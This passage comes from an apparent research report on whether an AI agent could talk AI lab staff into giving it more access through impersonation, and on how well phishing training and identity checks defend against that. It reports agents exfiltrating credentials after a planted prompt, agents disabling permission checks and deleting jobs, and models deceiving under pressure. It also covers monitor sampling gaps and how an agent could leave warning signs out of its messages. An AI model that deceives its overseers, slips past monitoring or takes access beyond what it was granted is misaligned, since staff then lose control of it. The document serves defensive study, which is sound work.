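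The click rates that Czybik and colleagues measured show how quickly this grows.

| People contacted | Generic AI email (*p* = 3.7%) | AI-personalised email (*p* = 10.4%) | Human-personalised email (*p* = 24.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11% | 28% | 56% |
| 10 | 31% | 67% | 94% |
| 50 | 85% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

With AI-personalised emails, contacting seven people is enough to make at least one click more likely than not, but a click does not always lead to a harmful approval. If one in every 20 clicks did, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of at least one harmful approval would be about 5 percent with ten people contacted and 23 percent with 50.

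The formula is inaccurate when people's responses are linked, as they were at Wiz. If each employee had independently had a 10.4 percent chance of being fooled, a message to 24 of them would have had about a 93 percent chance of fooling at least one. But they all heard the same flawed voice imitation, so they could all reject it for the same reason.

Suppose, for example, that half of an attacker's imitations fool nobody and the other half fool each person 20.8 percent of the time. The average success rate is still 10.4 percent, but the chance of fooling at least one of ten people is about 45 percent, well below the 67 percent in the table.

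Reports from early recipients can further lower the chance that an impostor succeeds. In 2024 someone used calls, texts and a deepfake voicemail to impersonate the chief executive of LastPass, a password management company. They contacted an employee on WhatsApp, which the company didn't use for business. SC Media reports that the employee ignored the messages and told the security team. The team could then warn everyone else, which would have made them harder to deceive.

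Suppose the impostor contacts people one at a time, each person who isn't deceived has a probability *r* of reporting the attempt, and a report ends it immediately. The chance of ever succeeding then can't exceed *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*), however many people the impostor contacts. If *p* is 10.4 percent and *r* is 20 percent, that limit is about 37 percent. With ten people, the chance is about 35 percent, roughly half of what the simple formula gives. The reporting rate here is made up, but even a modest one makes a large difference.

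Reporting a fraud can also protect other people. In March 2025 criminals posing as a property title company emailed a home buyer in Missouri, who wired more than $1.3 million to the wrong bank account. The account belonged to another scam victim, whom the criminals had told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The buyer reported the fraud, and the FBI got the bank to freeze the account. A month later, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The bank recognised it and contacted the city's bank, which recalled the money.

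Reports help much less if the impostor contacts everyone at once, because someone may comply before the first warning goes out. An impostor could also use a different name and request each time, so nobody realises the messages are connected. The people who fall for the deception are the least likely to report it. The employee at Arup had made all 15 transfers before he learned that anything was wrong.

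Links between people can also help the impostor. A deceived engineer may tell a colleague that the research lead has approved the change, and the colleague then hears it from a real person. One success then makes the next more likely, an effect the simple formula also leaves out.

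## Are AI lab staff harder to deceive than other employees?

No published study measures this. The closest thing to direct evidence is a single February 2026 exercise in which an Anthropic researcher phished a colleague. Indirect evidence suggests technical staff resist ordinary phishing somewhat better than other people, but they probably lose much of that advantage when a message looks like normal work.

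### A phish inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a red-team test, in which a company's own staff act as attackers to find weaknesses. A researcher emailed an employee asking for help running something, and attached a prompt to paste into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt read like routine instructions, but one of them told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The employee ran it. When Anthropic tried the same prompt another 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

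Anthropic doesn't say how many employees the researcher tried, so the case gives no success rate. It also doesn't say whose name was on the email. The case does show that someone who works at an AI company can miss an attack disguised as an everyday favour. Unlike the permission request, the prompt contained a harmful instruction that a close reader could have found.

In 2024 OpenAI reported that a group it linked to China had sent some of its employees malicious attachments while posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help. The company's filters stopped the messages before they reached work inboxes, so the attempt doesn't show whether the employees would have been deceived. An AI agent posting in the company's own chat wouldn't have to get past those filters.

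Measuring the risk properly would be difficult. Dassanayake and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet tested whether a model could manipulate people in pursuit of a goal such as disabling oversight. Their example of a passing standard is 99 percent confidence that a model succeeds less than 0.1 percent of the time on each task. Reaching that confidence would take about 4,600 independent attempts even if the model never succeeded, since 0.999 to the power of 4,600 is about 0.01.

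If an AI company sent its staff that many convincing forgeries, they would almost certainly learn to expect more. The company could test outside volunteers instead, but Dassanayake and colleagues would want evidence that the volunteers were at least as easy to deceive as the most susceptible employee. The company probably couldn't show that without testing its employees first.

### Does technical expertise help?

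Limited evidence suggests that technical people resist phishing better. For *Social Phishing* (2007), Jagatic and colleagues emailed Indiana University students a link to a page that asked for their university password. For 487 students, the email appeared to come from a friend, whom the researchers had identified from social networking sites. Another 94 received it from a stranger at the university. Of those who saw a friend's name, 72 percent entered their password, compared with 16 percent of the others. Technology students gave up their passwords less often than students of other subjects. But the experiment is about 20 years old, and people are more used to phishing now.

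Knowing about phishing doesn't seem to be enough to protect people from it. In *Phishing in an Academic Community* (2018), Diaz, Sherman and Joshi sent phishing emails to 1,350 students at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. Only some of the students answered a survey, but among those who did, students who said they understood what phishing was had clicked more often than students who knew nothing about it. Overconfidence is one possible explanation.

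Experts may also not use their technical knowledge until something seems wrong. Rick Wash interviewed 21 IT specialists for *How Experts Detect Phishing Scam Emails* (2020) and found that they began by reading an email as if it were genuine. They became suspicious when enough small details didn't fit, and only then looked at technical evidence, such as where a link led. An expert who never becomes suspicious never checks that evidence, and the permission request gives the engineer little reason for suspicion.

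The engineer's expertise could also help because someone who understands the cluster may realise how much an agent could do with write access, just as the nurses who knew Valium recognised a dangerous dose. But work at AI companies is highly specialised, and Dassanayake and colleagues point out that the resulting gaps in knowledge make deception harder to catch. The engineer may know the storage system well but not know whether the research lead's experiments need the access.

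### Skilled people who were deceived

Three recent cases involve people who knew far more about software or security than most employees do.

#### xz Utils

Lasse Collin, a Finnish programmer, had been the main maintainer of xz Utils for years. The compression tool is included in most versions of the Linux operating system. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful fixes. The following year, accounts that appeared to belong to frustrated users complained about the project's slow pace and pressed Collin to share control. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was an unpaid hobby. He gradually gave Jia Tan more authority, including the right to publish new versions.

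In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor, which could have let its creator run commands on a huge number of servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it a month later because logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. By then it had mainly reached test versions of Linux. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, or proved that the people behind Jia Tan also ran the complaining accounts, though many security researchers think they did.

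Collin's technical skill was of little use because Jia Tan's early work was good. He would have had to question the motives of the one person helping him. The agent in the AISI incident tried to get a similar result in a day and a half and failed. But an agent that has worked for an AI company for months has already earned, by doing its job, the kind of trust that took Jia Tan two years to build.

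#### Axios

Axios is a free software package that programmers download about 100 million times a week. In March 2026 its lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, heard from someone posing as the founder of a real company. The impostor invited him to a convincing Slack workspace in the company's name and then to a video meeting. During the meeting, he saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He installed what he took to be the update, which gave the attackers control of his machine. They used it to publish two malicious versions of Axios, which were available for about three hours. Google's security researchers attributed the attack to a North Korean group.

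Saayman knew well what malicious software could do, but he still installed the attackers' software himself. Each step looked like ordinary business between two people in the industry, and when the message about the update appeared, he was in a meeting with people waiting for him. A secure login offers little protection once an attacker controls the computer.

#### KnowBe4

KnowBe4, which sells training in recognising social engineering, revealed in July 2024 that it had unknowingly hired a North Korean operative as a software engineer. He had used a stolen American identity. The company had interviewed him four times by video, checked his references and run a background check. His application photo was a stock image altered with AI, and his face on the calls matched it well enough to pass.

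KnowBe4 sent the new hire a laptop. He began loading malware onto it almost immediately, and security software raised an alert. When staff contacted him, he said he was trying to fix a problem with his router, then stopped responding. They cut the laptop off about 25 minutes after the first alert. KnowBe4 said he had not reached any of its data, partly because new employees started with very limited access.

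The applicant repeatedly fooled his interviewers, even though they worked for a company that has expertise in this kind of deception. The defence that worked was monitoring his laptop's activity, which didn't depend on anyone doubting him.

These cases show that a patient attacker can win over a skilled person by giving them something they want, such as help with a neglected project, a business contact or a good applicant. They don't show that experts are as easy to deceive as everyone else, because most of the attempts that experts ignore never become public. Human attackers have to choose carefully which targets are worth months of effort. An AI agent might be able to put that much effort into many targets at once, although no public case has shown one doing so.

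### What could make a lab easier to deceive?

Requests for wider access have become normal. Anthropic writes that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused outright to do a year earlier. An engineer who has spent a year giving agents more permissions has less reason to find another request strange.

Engineers who work with agents also approve many requests. By default, Claude Code originally asked its users for permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93 percent of these requests, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them. Most of the requests were presumably harmless and right to approve, so the 93 percent isn't an error rate. It also covers Claude Code users in general, not only staff at AI companies. But someone who is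 used to approving requests will find it easy to approve a harmful one.

Experienced users turned on automatic approval about twice as often as new ones, but they also interrupted the agent more often while it was working. They seem to watch for signs of trouble instead of checking each step. That can work well for a coding task, where mistakes appear on the screen, but it would work less well for the permission request, because the agent could use its new access over the weekend while the engineer was at home.

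Lab staff have dismissed real warnings even when nobody was deceiving them, which is the kind of mistake an impostor needs them to make. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find flaws in its training environments, the simulated tasks that models practise on, and staff review what the monitors flag. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that reviewers had sometimes dismissed real flaws as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in use longer. That spring, its staff had been creating environments faster than its review system could check them.

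Short, informal chat messages and public recordings of senior staff probably also make impersonation easier, though the evidence for both comes from outside AI companies. Agents that write on people's behalf may add to the problem, because the research lead could have approved a message that sounds like AI.

AI agents may also read staff chats. After the phishing exercise, Anthropic's staff posted the successful prompt in Slack and discussed it there until someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The researchers added a marker to the thread to help them notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

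### What could make it harder?

AI companies have stronger technical security than most of the firms in the fraud figures. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's document of the same name, lists ten controls that protect Claude's weights. It mentions hardware security keys, two-person approval for access to the weights, and a rule that staff with powerful cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Anthropic has also reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to the weights or to customer data.

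These controls mainly protect accounts, and cutting permanent access may leave engineers with more requests for temporary access to judge. Anthropic designed its protections for model weights to withstand criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders. An AI agent with a company account is arguably closer to an insider than to an outside attacker.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that staff use Claude Mythos Preview heavily as an autonomous agent, but that the model doesn't have permission to manage access controls. With this safeguard, an agent that wants more access has to find a technical way around the restriction or get access from a person who can grant it.

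Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents had wide gaps in mid-July 2026. One of its two main monitors checked 25 percent of the more consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2 percent of most other internal traffic in which models used tools. AI-control researchers reviewed about 50 cases a week by hand. All the incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests happened in the traffic checked at 0.2 percent. If an agent sent 100 forged messages in that traffic and the monitor sampled them at random, it would have about an 18 percent chance of checking at least one. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring, so that chance should be higher now.

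In another incident, an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company wasn't recording gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started several others with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs had disappeared. A forged message could deceive staff without leaving such a visible sign.

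Lab staff also know more about AI than most people, and some work in small teams whose members know each other well. Either could make them harder to deceive, but the evidence is weak. The Anthropic employee presumably knew a lot about AI and still ran the prompt. The experiments on recognising friends were small and found only modest benefits. The largest AI companies now have thousands of employees, and many more people work for them indirectly. About 50,000 people have provided feedback on Anthropic's models through outside vendors, and only the vendors vetted them. Few of them could give an agent more access, but the attack on Marks and Spencer also began with a third party.

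| Feature | Likely effect | What the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Wider access for agents is routine | Easier to deceive | Anthropic's account of its own practice; the effect on staff is an inference |
| Many approvals a day | Easier | Data on Claude Code users, who are mostly not lab staff |
| Informal requests between colleagues | Easier | One successful phish at Anthropic |
| Public recordings of senior staff | Easier | Voice-cloning experiments on the general public |
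| Agents that write for people | Easier | Inference only |
| Hardware keys and limited access | Harder, mainly for stolen accounts | Controls that Anthropic has disclosed |
| Logging and monitoring | Harder where coverage is good | Anthropic's coverage figures and incidents |
| Awareness of the threat | Possibly harder | Mixed results from students and experts |
| Small teams | Possibly harder | Small experiments with friends |

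### How do AI developers treat the risk?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all publish rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to use without extra protection. All three have considered manipulation, but mostly as something a malicious user might do to the public.

#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind (2025) added "harmful manipulation" to its safety framework in September 2025 as a critical capability level, the point at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. The definition, as quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings.

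Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* version 3.1 (April 2026), the newest listed on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page, still classes harmful manipulation as misuse, which Google defines as harm by people who use its models. If a model reaches the threshold for harmful manipulation, the framework requires Google to reduce the risk before releasing the model to the public, but not before staff use it internally.

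Google deals separately with models that might act against their developers' wishes, and there its requirements do extend to high-risk internal use. But in that part it tracks stealth and the model's awareness of its own situation. Its tests of whether models can manipulate people belong to a different part, which covers misuse by outsiders. Neither part would therefore cover an agent that forged a message from a research lead.

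Google DeepMind has tested manipulation on more people than anyone else discussed here. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India. The researchers measured each participant's attitudes, then randomly assigned participants to material without AI, a model instructed to manipulate them, or a model given a goal but no such instructions. Afterwards, they measured attitudes again and gave participants a chance to act, for example in a simulated investment.

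The models used manipulative tactics most when the researchers explicitly told them to. The models were least effective on health, where the researchers tried to influence which dietary supplements people preferred. Success on one subject didn't predict success on another, so a model that can sell someone a bad investment may not be able to get an engineer to grant access. The participants weren't lab staff, and the models spoke as AI systems rather than as anyone the participants knew. The team plans to study audio, video and agents next, which would bring its tests much closer to impersonation.

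#### OpenAI

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in 2023, made persuasion one of four risks that the company would track in every major model. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in April 2025, saying it would deal with the problem through its usage policies, such as limits on political campaigning, and by investigating misuse. Under the new rules, OpenAI tracks a risk only if the potential harm is severe, measurable, new, and either too sudden or too permanent to fix afterwards. Persuading one engineer to give a model access to its own weights might meet that last condition, even though persuasion across a whole society may well not.

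The 2025 framework lists "undermining safeguards" as an area for further research and includes deception under it. A forged approval from a manager would fit better there than under persuasion.

OpenAI had also tested persuasion on people before it made the change. In 2024, it surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states about political questions to test GPT-4o. Recordings of the model's voice shifted their opinions 78 percent as much as recordings of a human did, and conversations with the model shifted them 65 percent as much as conversations with a person. Little of the shift remained a week later. This is more reassuring about elections than about impersonation, because an impostor who wants access needs an engineer to believe the message for only a few minutes.

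#### Anthropic

Anthropic's 2026 risk reports discuss the manipulation of staff, but only as a small part of other dangers. In February Anthropic set out eight ways a misaligned Claude Opus 4.6 might contribute to a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or copying its weights to an outside computer. Two of them involve social engineering. In one, the model persuades staff that a suspicious result is normal and not worth investigating, and in the other, it offers an innocent explanation for a backdoor that an engineer has found in its code.

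The April update for Mythos Preview repeats both points. In each case the model uses deception to hide something it has already done, whereas the agent in the permission request uses it to gain access. The update's discussion of a model copying its weights out of the company covers monitoring and technical barriers, but not the possibility that the model deceives an employee into helping.

The August report returned to a list of eight dangers, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* reproduces, and deceiving staff is still not one of them. Anthropic argues that the list is sufficient. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds the list useful but objects that a company can't rule out other dangers by explaining how it has dealt with eight it thought of in advance. Impersonation is a reasonable example of such a danger, although Anthropic could answer that it is just one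 method a model might use to bring about one of the eight.

Anthropic also argues that a misbehaving model would probably have to try several times, and that the company's monitors would catch at least one attempt. Mowshowitz doubts this because Anthropic did not notice that its models had attacked real websites during tests until it reviewed old records. A model impersonating someone would probably give itself away if it had to persuade ten people, but it might need only one attempt if it chose the right engineer and the right moment, such as a Friday evening.

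Anthropic has some evidence that its models will deceive people under pressure. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that in some tests, Opus 4.6 was more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive other participants when researchers told it to single-mindedly pursue one narrow objective. In August, Anthropic raised its overall risk estimate for misaligned models from "very low" to "low", mainly because of the AISI incident.

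Outside evaluators now work under stricter rules as well. Since August, Anthropic has asked organisations that test its models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to state in every prompt which targets and actions are allowed, and to monitor the model's reasoning and behaviour as it works. The published rules focus on networks and computer systems and don't specifically require evaluators to forbid a model from deceiving people, though a careful evaluator could do so.

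### Would an attack probably succeed?

Dassanayake and colleagues argue that an AI system would succeed in manipulating a company's staff if the company had no defences aimed at manipulation. They cite 2024 tests by Google DeepMind in which models tried to trick participants into actions such as clicking a suspicious link or running code. Manipulation and deception were the most advanced of the dangerous abilities tested. Dassanayake and colleagues also note that research on controlling AI systems has concentrated on malicious code, and that manipulation can look just like helpful assistance.

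The phish at Anthropic and the Axios case both support the view that lab staff are vulnerable too, since both victims were technical people who did something harmful because it looked like routine work. Models have also become much more capable since Dassanayake and colleagues wrote.

But their claim depends on the company having no targeted defences, and some general defences serve much the same purpose. KnowBe4's security software stopped a deceptive new employee within half an hour, though it wasn't designed to judge whether he was lying. The people behind the xz and Axios attacks could also prepare for weeks or years in private, which an agent running on its employer's computers can't count on.

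The claim also covers both major and routine requests. A model trying to obtain Anthropic's weights by impersonation would have to deceive at least two people, both of whom would know how unusual the request was. But it might have to deceive only one person to get write access to a storage area until Monday, and that person might have granted the same access to other agents that month.

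## Does training people to spot impersonation work?

Training makes people slightly better at spotting deceptive messages, though in some trials it made no difference or did harm. In one of the largest trials, trained hospital staff fell for 1.7 percentage points fewer test emails than untrained staff. The evidence is better for encouraging people to report suspicious messages quickly. All the large trials used template emails written for many recipients, so applying their results to a careful imitation of one colleague is an inference.

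Employers use three main kinds of training, often together. Staff take an annual online course, usually videos followed by a quiz. They also receive simulated phishing emails during the year. Anyone who falls for one may see a short lesson about what they missed. Researchers call this *embedded training*. The theory is that people learn best straight after a mistake, but people who ignore the simulated email get no lesson.

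### Four large trials

Four large trials compared trained and untrained staff at real workplaces. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) followed staff at UC San Diego Health, an American hospital system. The hospital randomly divided them into five groups and sent everyone one test phishing email a month. Four groups saw different versions of a lesson when they clicked the link in the email, while the fifth saw only an error page.

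Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, studied an American financial technology firm. The firm gave nearly everyone a video course, which included practice exercises for half of them, and then sent each person one test email within three months.

Researchers at ETH Zurich ran the other two trials, each with a large company. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports a 15-month trial that assigned half the participants to see a lesson page if they fell for a test. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) describes a six-week trial that compared lessons with warnings and rewards.

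| Trial | Participants | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 19,789 hospital staff, 8 months | Staff who saw an error page | Trained staff failed 1.7 points fewer tests |
| Rozema and Davis | 12,511 staff, one email each | 462 untrained staff | 10.5% of trained and 9.8% of untrained staff clicked |
| Lain and colleagues, 15 months | 14,733 staff, 8 emails each | Half of the staff, who saw no lesson | 2,730 unsafe actions with lessons, 2,155 without |
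| Lain and colleagues, 6 weeks | 4,554 staff, 3 emails each | Staff who got no lesson or warning | Of those who failed at least one test, 0.7% failed all three with lessons and 7.9% without |

The hospital's result is the most reliable, because its groups were large and randomly assigned. Trained staff were about 9.5 percent less likely to fail a test, but the choice of email had a much larger effect on failure rates. Fewer than 2 percent of staff clicked on a fake password reset, while 31 percent clicked on a fake change to the vacation policy. By the eighth month, 56 percent had clicked on at least one test email.

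The hospital also required everyone to take an annual course. Ho and colleagues found that people who had just completed it clicked about as often as people who had taken it more than a year earlier. They couldn't compare either group with people who had never taken it.

Rozema and Davis's title claims more than their data support. The firm had to train almost everyone for legal reasons, which left few untrained people for comparison. Their result is compatible with anything from a drop of about 2 percentage points in the click rate to a rise of 3.5, so it doesn't contradict the small benefit found at the hospital.

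### How could a lesson make people worse?

In the 15-month trial, staff in the lesson group took an unsafe action, such as entering a password, on about 4.6 percent of the test emails, compared with 3.7 percent for the other half of the staff.

The lesson page may have reassured people. Of the employees who remembered seeing it, 43 percent said in a questionnaire that it had made them feel safe, and 40 percent chose the answer that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some people interviewed after the six-week trial thought that a test had been a real attack and that the lesson page was a system that had blocked it, which would give them less reason to be careful next time. But only 151 people completed the questionnaire, and their answers can't show that reassurance caused the extra mistakes.

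Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, found a similar pattern in the records of 19,341 university employees. People who clicked on one test email clicked on the next one 20 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for people who hadn't. Most of that gap came from lasting differences between people, but Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and then seeing the lesson raised the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points.

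Lessons that marked the flaws in the email seemed to make the problem slightly worse, while lessons that urged people to report suspicious messages seemed to reduce it. The university hadn't assigned these lessons at random, so other differences between the emails could explain part of the pattern.

In the six-week trial, lessons reduced repeat failures, but so did an email warning staff that another failure would mean compulsory training. The email didn't teach staff to recognise phishing, so Lain and colleagues concluded that both worked mainly by reminding people to pay attention. Almost all the people they interviewed had skipped the lesson, and the few who read it felt they already knew the material.

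The test emails in that trial came about two weeks apart, compared with roughly two months in the longer one. If the benefit comes from a reminder that soon wears off, the difference in timing could explain why only the shorter trial found a benefit. The shorter trial's result also depends on very few people. Among those who had failed a test, one of 151 in the lesson group went on to fail all three, compared with ten of 127 in the comparison group.

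A warning shown with the message may work much better. In the 15-month trial, Lain and colleagues put a short warning above some of the test emails, which cut clicks by almost two-thirds. But the warnings appeared only on fakes, so staff may have learned that any email with a warning was fake. The method also depends on software flagging the message, which it might not do if an AI agent writes from a real company account.

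### Why other studies find bigger gains

Companies that sell training report much larger improvements. According to KnowBe4 figures in ITPro's *Employee phishing training is working*, the share of staff likely to fall for a test drops from about a third to 19 percent after three months. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) followed about 1,300 employees of 20 related European companies for a year. Anyone who failed a test had to take a lesson. The failure rate fell from 8.5 percent in January to an average of 4.2 percent in the last three months.

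Neither set of figures includes an untrained group for comparison, so emails that were simply easier to spot could look like progress. In Tóth and colleagues' study, the emails' success rates ranged from zero to 36 percent. Rozema and Davis point out that a company could meet a target such as a 2 percent click rate just by sending easy tests.

Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70 percent of the people who failed a test never failed another, but most of them probably wouldn't have failed again anyway. Suppose everyone received ten emails and had a 5.1 percent chance of falling for each, the average in the study. About 78 percent of those who failed a test would never fail another, even if they learned nothing.

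Results also differ between studies because the studies measure different things. *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on End-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) combined 69 studies and found a clear benefit overall. According to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *the way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, the average effect was a fairly large 0.75 standard deviations. But 48 of the studies measured outcomes such as knowledge, attitudes and intentions. Only 33 measured behaviour, and some of those relied on what people said they did. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the team's conclusion that changes in behaviour "can only be observed minimally".

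So training teaches people something, but they don't necessarily use it at work. Someone taking a quiz knows that some of the emails are fake and has nothing else to do. Volunteers in laboratory studies also take the lessons more seriously. In one study that Ho and colleagues cite, volunteers spent 15 minutes on the training. At the hospital, staff spent less than ten seconds on more than half of the lessons and completed only 24 percent of all lessons.

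Interactive lessons might help people who finish them. Hospital staff who had completed one were 19 percent less likely to fail a later test than those who had received one but not finished it. But they chose to finish, so they may already have been more careful, and forcing everyone to finish might not produce the same benefit. In the six-week trial, compulsory training did not help people who had already failed two tests.

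The benefits of training also fade. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which quiz scores rose after training but within four or five months were no better than before. In another study, the improvement disappeared after one month. An annual course could therefore leave staff without its benefits for most of the year.

### Can people learn to recognise a cloned voice or a fake face?

Brief training hasn't helped people recognise cloned voices. In 2023, Kimberly Mai and colleagues at University College London tested more than 500 people, who correctly identified fake speech 73 percent of the time, according to Scimex's *People struggle to identify speech deepfakes even after training* (2023). Popular Science's *Deepfake audio already fools people nearly 25 percent of the time* reports that participants who had heard examples of fakes beforehand did no better than the rest.

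Neuroscience News' *Deepfake Detection* describes the experiment mentioned earlier, in which training changed listeners' brain responses but not their judgements. The 30 participants trained for about 12 minutes by listening to voices labelled "human" or "AI". Longer training might work better, but cloned voices are also improving.

The evidence for faces is more encouraging. In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) taught people to judge their overall impression of a face, because teaching them to look for specific errors had been largely ineffective. Participants considered six qualities, including symmetry, attractiveness and how memorable the face was. ANU's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* reports that all the participants improved and that the best became almost perfect.

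However, the researchers used faces made by StyleGAN, an older image generator that creates people who don't exist. They don't yet know whether the skill lasts or works on other kinds of fakes. It might not work at all on a deepfake of the research lead, because the fake face would have the same proportions as the real one.

Training can also make people more suspicious without making them more accurate. Most phishing trials can't detect this, because they measure only how staff respond to fakes.

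People seem to have grown more suspicious of real voices even without training. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people. Listeners correctly identified 64.1 percent of the real recordings, down from 72.7 percent in a 2021 study, while their accuracy on fakes stayed about the same. Since fakes have improved, the extra suspicion may have helped listeners keep up with them, but it also meant they wrongly rejected about 86 more of every 1,000 real recordings.

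### Reporting instead of recognising

One employee's report can help protect the rest, as in the LastPass case. The 15-month trial tested this by adding a button to the company's email program for reporting suspicious messages.

About 10 percent of reports of test emails arrived within five minutes, 20 percent within 15 minutes, and 30 to 40 percent within half an hour. Staff kept reporting at a steady rate throughout the trial. Lain and colleagues estimate that if 100 people at a company received the same phishing email, between 8 and 25 would report it, and the first report would probably arrive within five minutes. In the final five months, staff reports would have helped the company detect 252 real phishing campaigns.

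At Rozema and Davis's firm, people were often too slow to report test emails. Of the 17 emails that received both a report and a click, only nine were reported before the first click.

It is less clear how to get people to report more. In the 15-month trial, people who were told they had correctly reported a malicious email went on to report more. In the six-week trial, promising people a box of chocolates made no difference. An abstract from CERIAS (2026), a security research centre at Purdue University, describes an experiment in which staff who had done interactive training reported 37 percent more often than untrained staff. But in Rozema and Davis's full study, the reporting rates were 9.9 and 8.9 percent, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

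These numbers give a rough idea of how much reporting could help an AI company. In the 15-month trial, office workers who used computers frequently reported 22 percent of the test emails. Suppose an agent sends the permission request to ten engineers at once, and each engineer, acting independently, is as likely to report it as those workers were, and as quick.

| Time since the messages arrived | Chance that at least one engineer has reported |
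|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 20% |
| 30 minutes | About 55% |
| Eventually | 92% |

The first report would often come too late to stop an engineer from granting the access, but the company could still withdraw it. The chances in the table are probably too high for a good imitation, because the test emails contained flaws that people could notice.

Reporting helps least when the agent writes to only one engineer and that engineer believes the message. Among people in the 15-month trial who took an unsafe action and saw no lesson page telling them so, only 6 percent reported the email immediately afterwards.

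### What would help people who oversee AI?

An overseer could face a message with no visible sign that it is fake. Rozema and Davis rated their test emails on a scale from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which considers how many visible flaws an email has and how well it fits the recipient's normal work. Staff clicked on 7 percent of the easy emails and 15 percent of the hard ones, which had few flaws and seemed relevant to their jobs. The permission request would rate as even harder on this scale.

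Their data weakly suggest that training helped more with hard emails than with easy ones. But if the emails were spread evenly, only about 170 untrained people received a hard one, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Rozema and Davis also question whether the scale will remain useful as AI produces phishing emails without the usual flaws.

Tóth and colleagues' results suggest that staff should worry about more than urgent orders from a boss. Emails that appealed to helpfulness or seemed to come from inside the company fooled people slightly more often, while urgency and authority made no measurable difference. The most successful email, like the permission request, looked like a routine part of the job. It was a fake notification that someone had mentioned the recipient in Jira, a tool for tracking work. It fooled 36 percent of recipients, though only two of the 30 groups received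 it.

An AI agent with access to internal documents could also read the training material and learn from a list of warning signs what to leave out of its message. But a rule that engineers must call the research lead before changing an agent's permissions still works if the agent knows about it.

Teaching overseers which requests always need a check therefore makes more sense than teaching them what a fake looks like, because an engineer who follows such a rule doesn't have to suspect anything first. However, the trials measured clicks, passwords and reports, not whether people called anyone back, so they provide no direct evidence that training would make engineers follow the rule. People in the six-week trial often blamed their mistakes on workload, and a busy engineer could forget a rule just as easily as a warning sign.

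Practice might make the rule easier to remember. Lain and colleagues suggest replacing surprise tests with announced drills, like fire drills, in which employees receive an email labelled as a test, with instructions to report it. An AI company could run similar drills with requests for access, so that engineers practise the check. The company wouldn't need to deceive anyone, and it would learn how long the check takes and whether the research lead can be reached on a Friday evening.

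### What does suspicion cost?

The most obvious drawback is false alarms. Apart from the test emails, staff in the 15-month trial reported 7,191 messages, of which about half were harmless and another third were spam or unwanted newsletters. Software sorted most of them, so the IT department examined only about 1.5 a day from more than 21,000 employees. Doubting a phone call is more of a burden, because it interrupts both people and no software can resolve the doubt afterwards.

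Tests and lessons also take time and can annoy people. Studies cited by Ho and colleagues found that simulated phishing can increase stress and make staff tired of security warnings. The people interviewed after the six-week trial mostly approved of the tests, but they had volunteered for the interviews, and their company had been running such tests for years.

Tests that imitate a boss or a relative could do more damage to trust, which may be one reason there is so little evidence about them. Rozema and Davis left out emails about family emergencies to avoid distressing staff. The 15-month trial was supposed to include a fake message from the chief executive, but the company cancelled that test after it confused staff.

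## Which identity checks still work when the imitation is perfect?

A check still works against a perfect imitation if it depends on something the impostor doesn't have, such as the real person's phone, a cryptographic key or a body. Checks that depend on how someone looks, sounds or writes stop working, however carefully people apply them. For the permission request, the best check is probably to call the research lead on a number from the staff directory, because the lead can also say whether they wanted the change.

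*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), the current standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applies the same principle to logins. It treats a login as proof that someone controls certain secrets. Faces, fingerprints and voices don't count as secrets, because other people can copy them without permission. Under the guidelines, a service may use a face or fingerprint only together with a physical device, and may not use voice comparison at all. A face or fingerprint system must wrongly match no more than one stranger in 10,000, but that test uses strangers who aren't trying to impersonate anyone.

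NIST's guidelines for US government online services don't allow software to verify a person's identity by comparing voices. An engineer who trusts a caller because the voice sounds right is relying on the same comparison, though applying the guidelines to conversations between colleagues is an inference.

### Personal questions and code words

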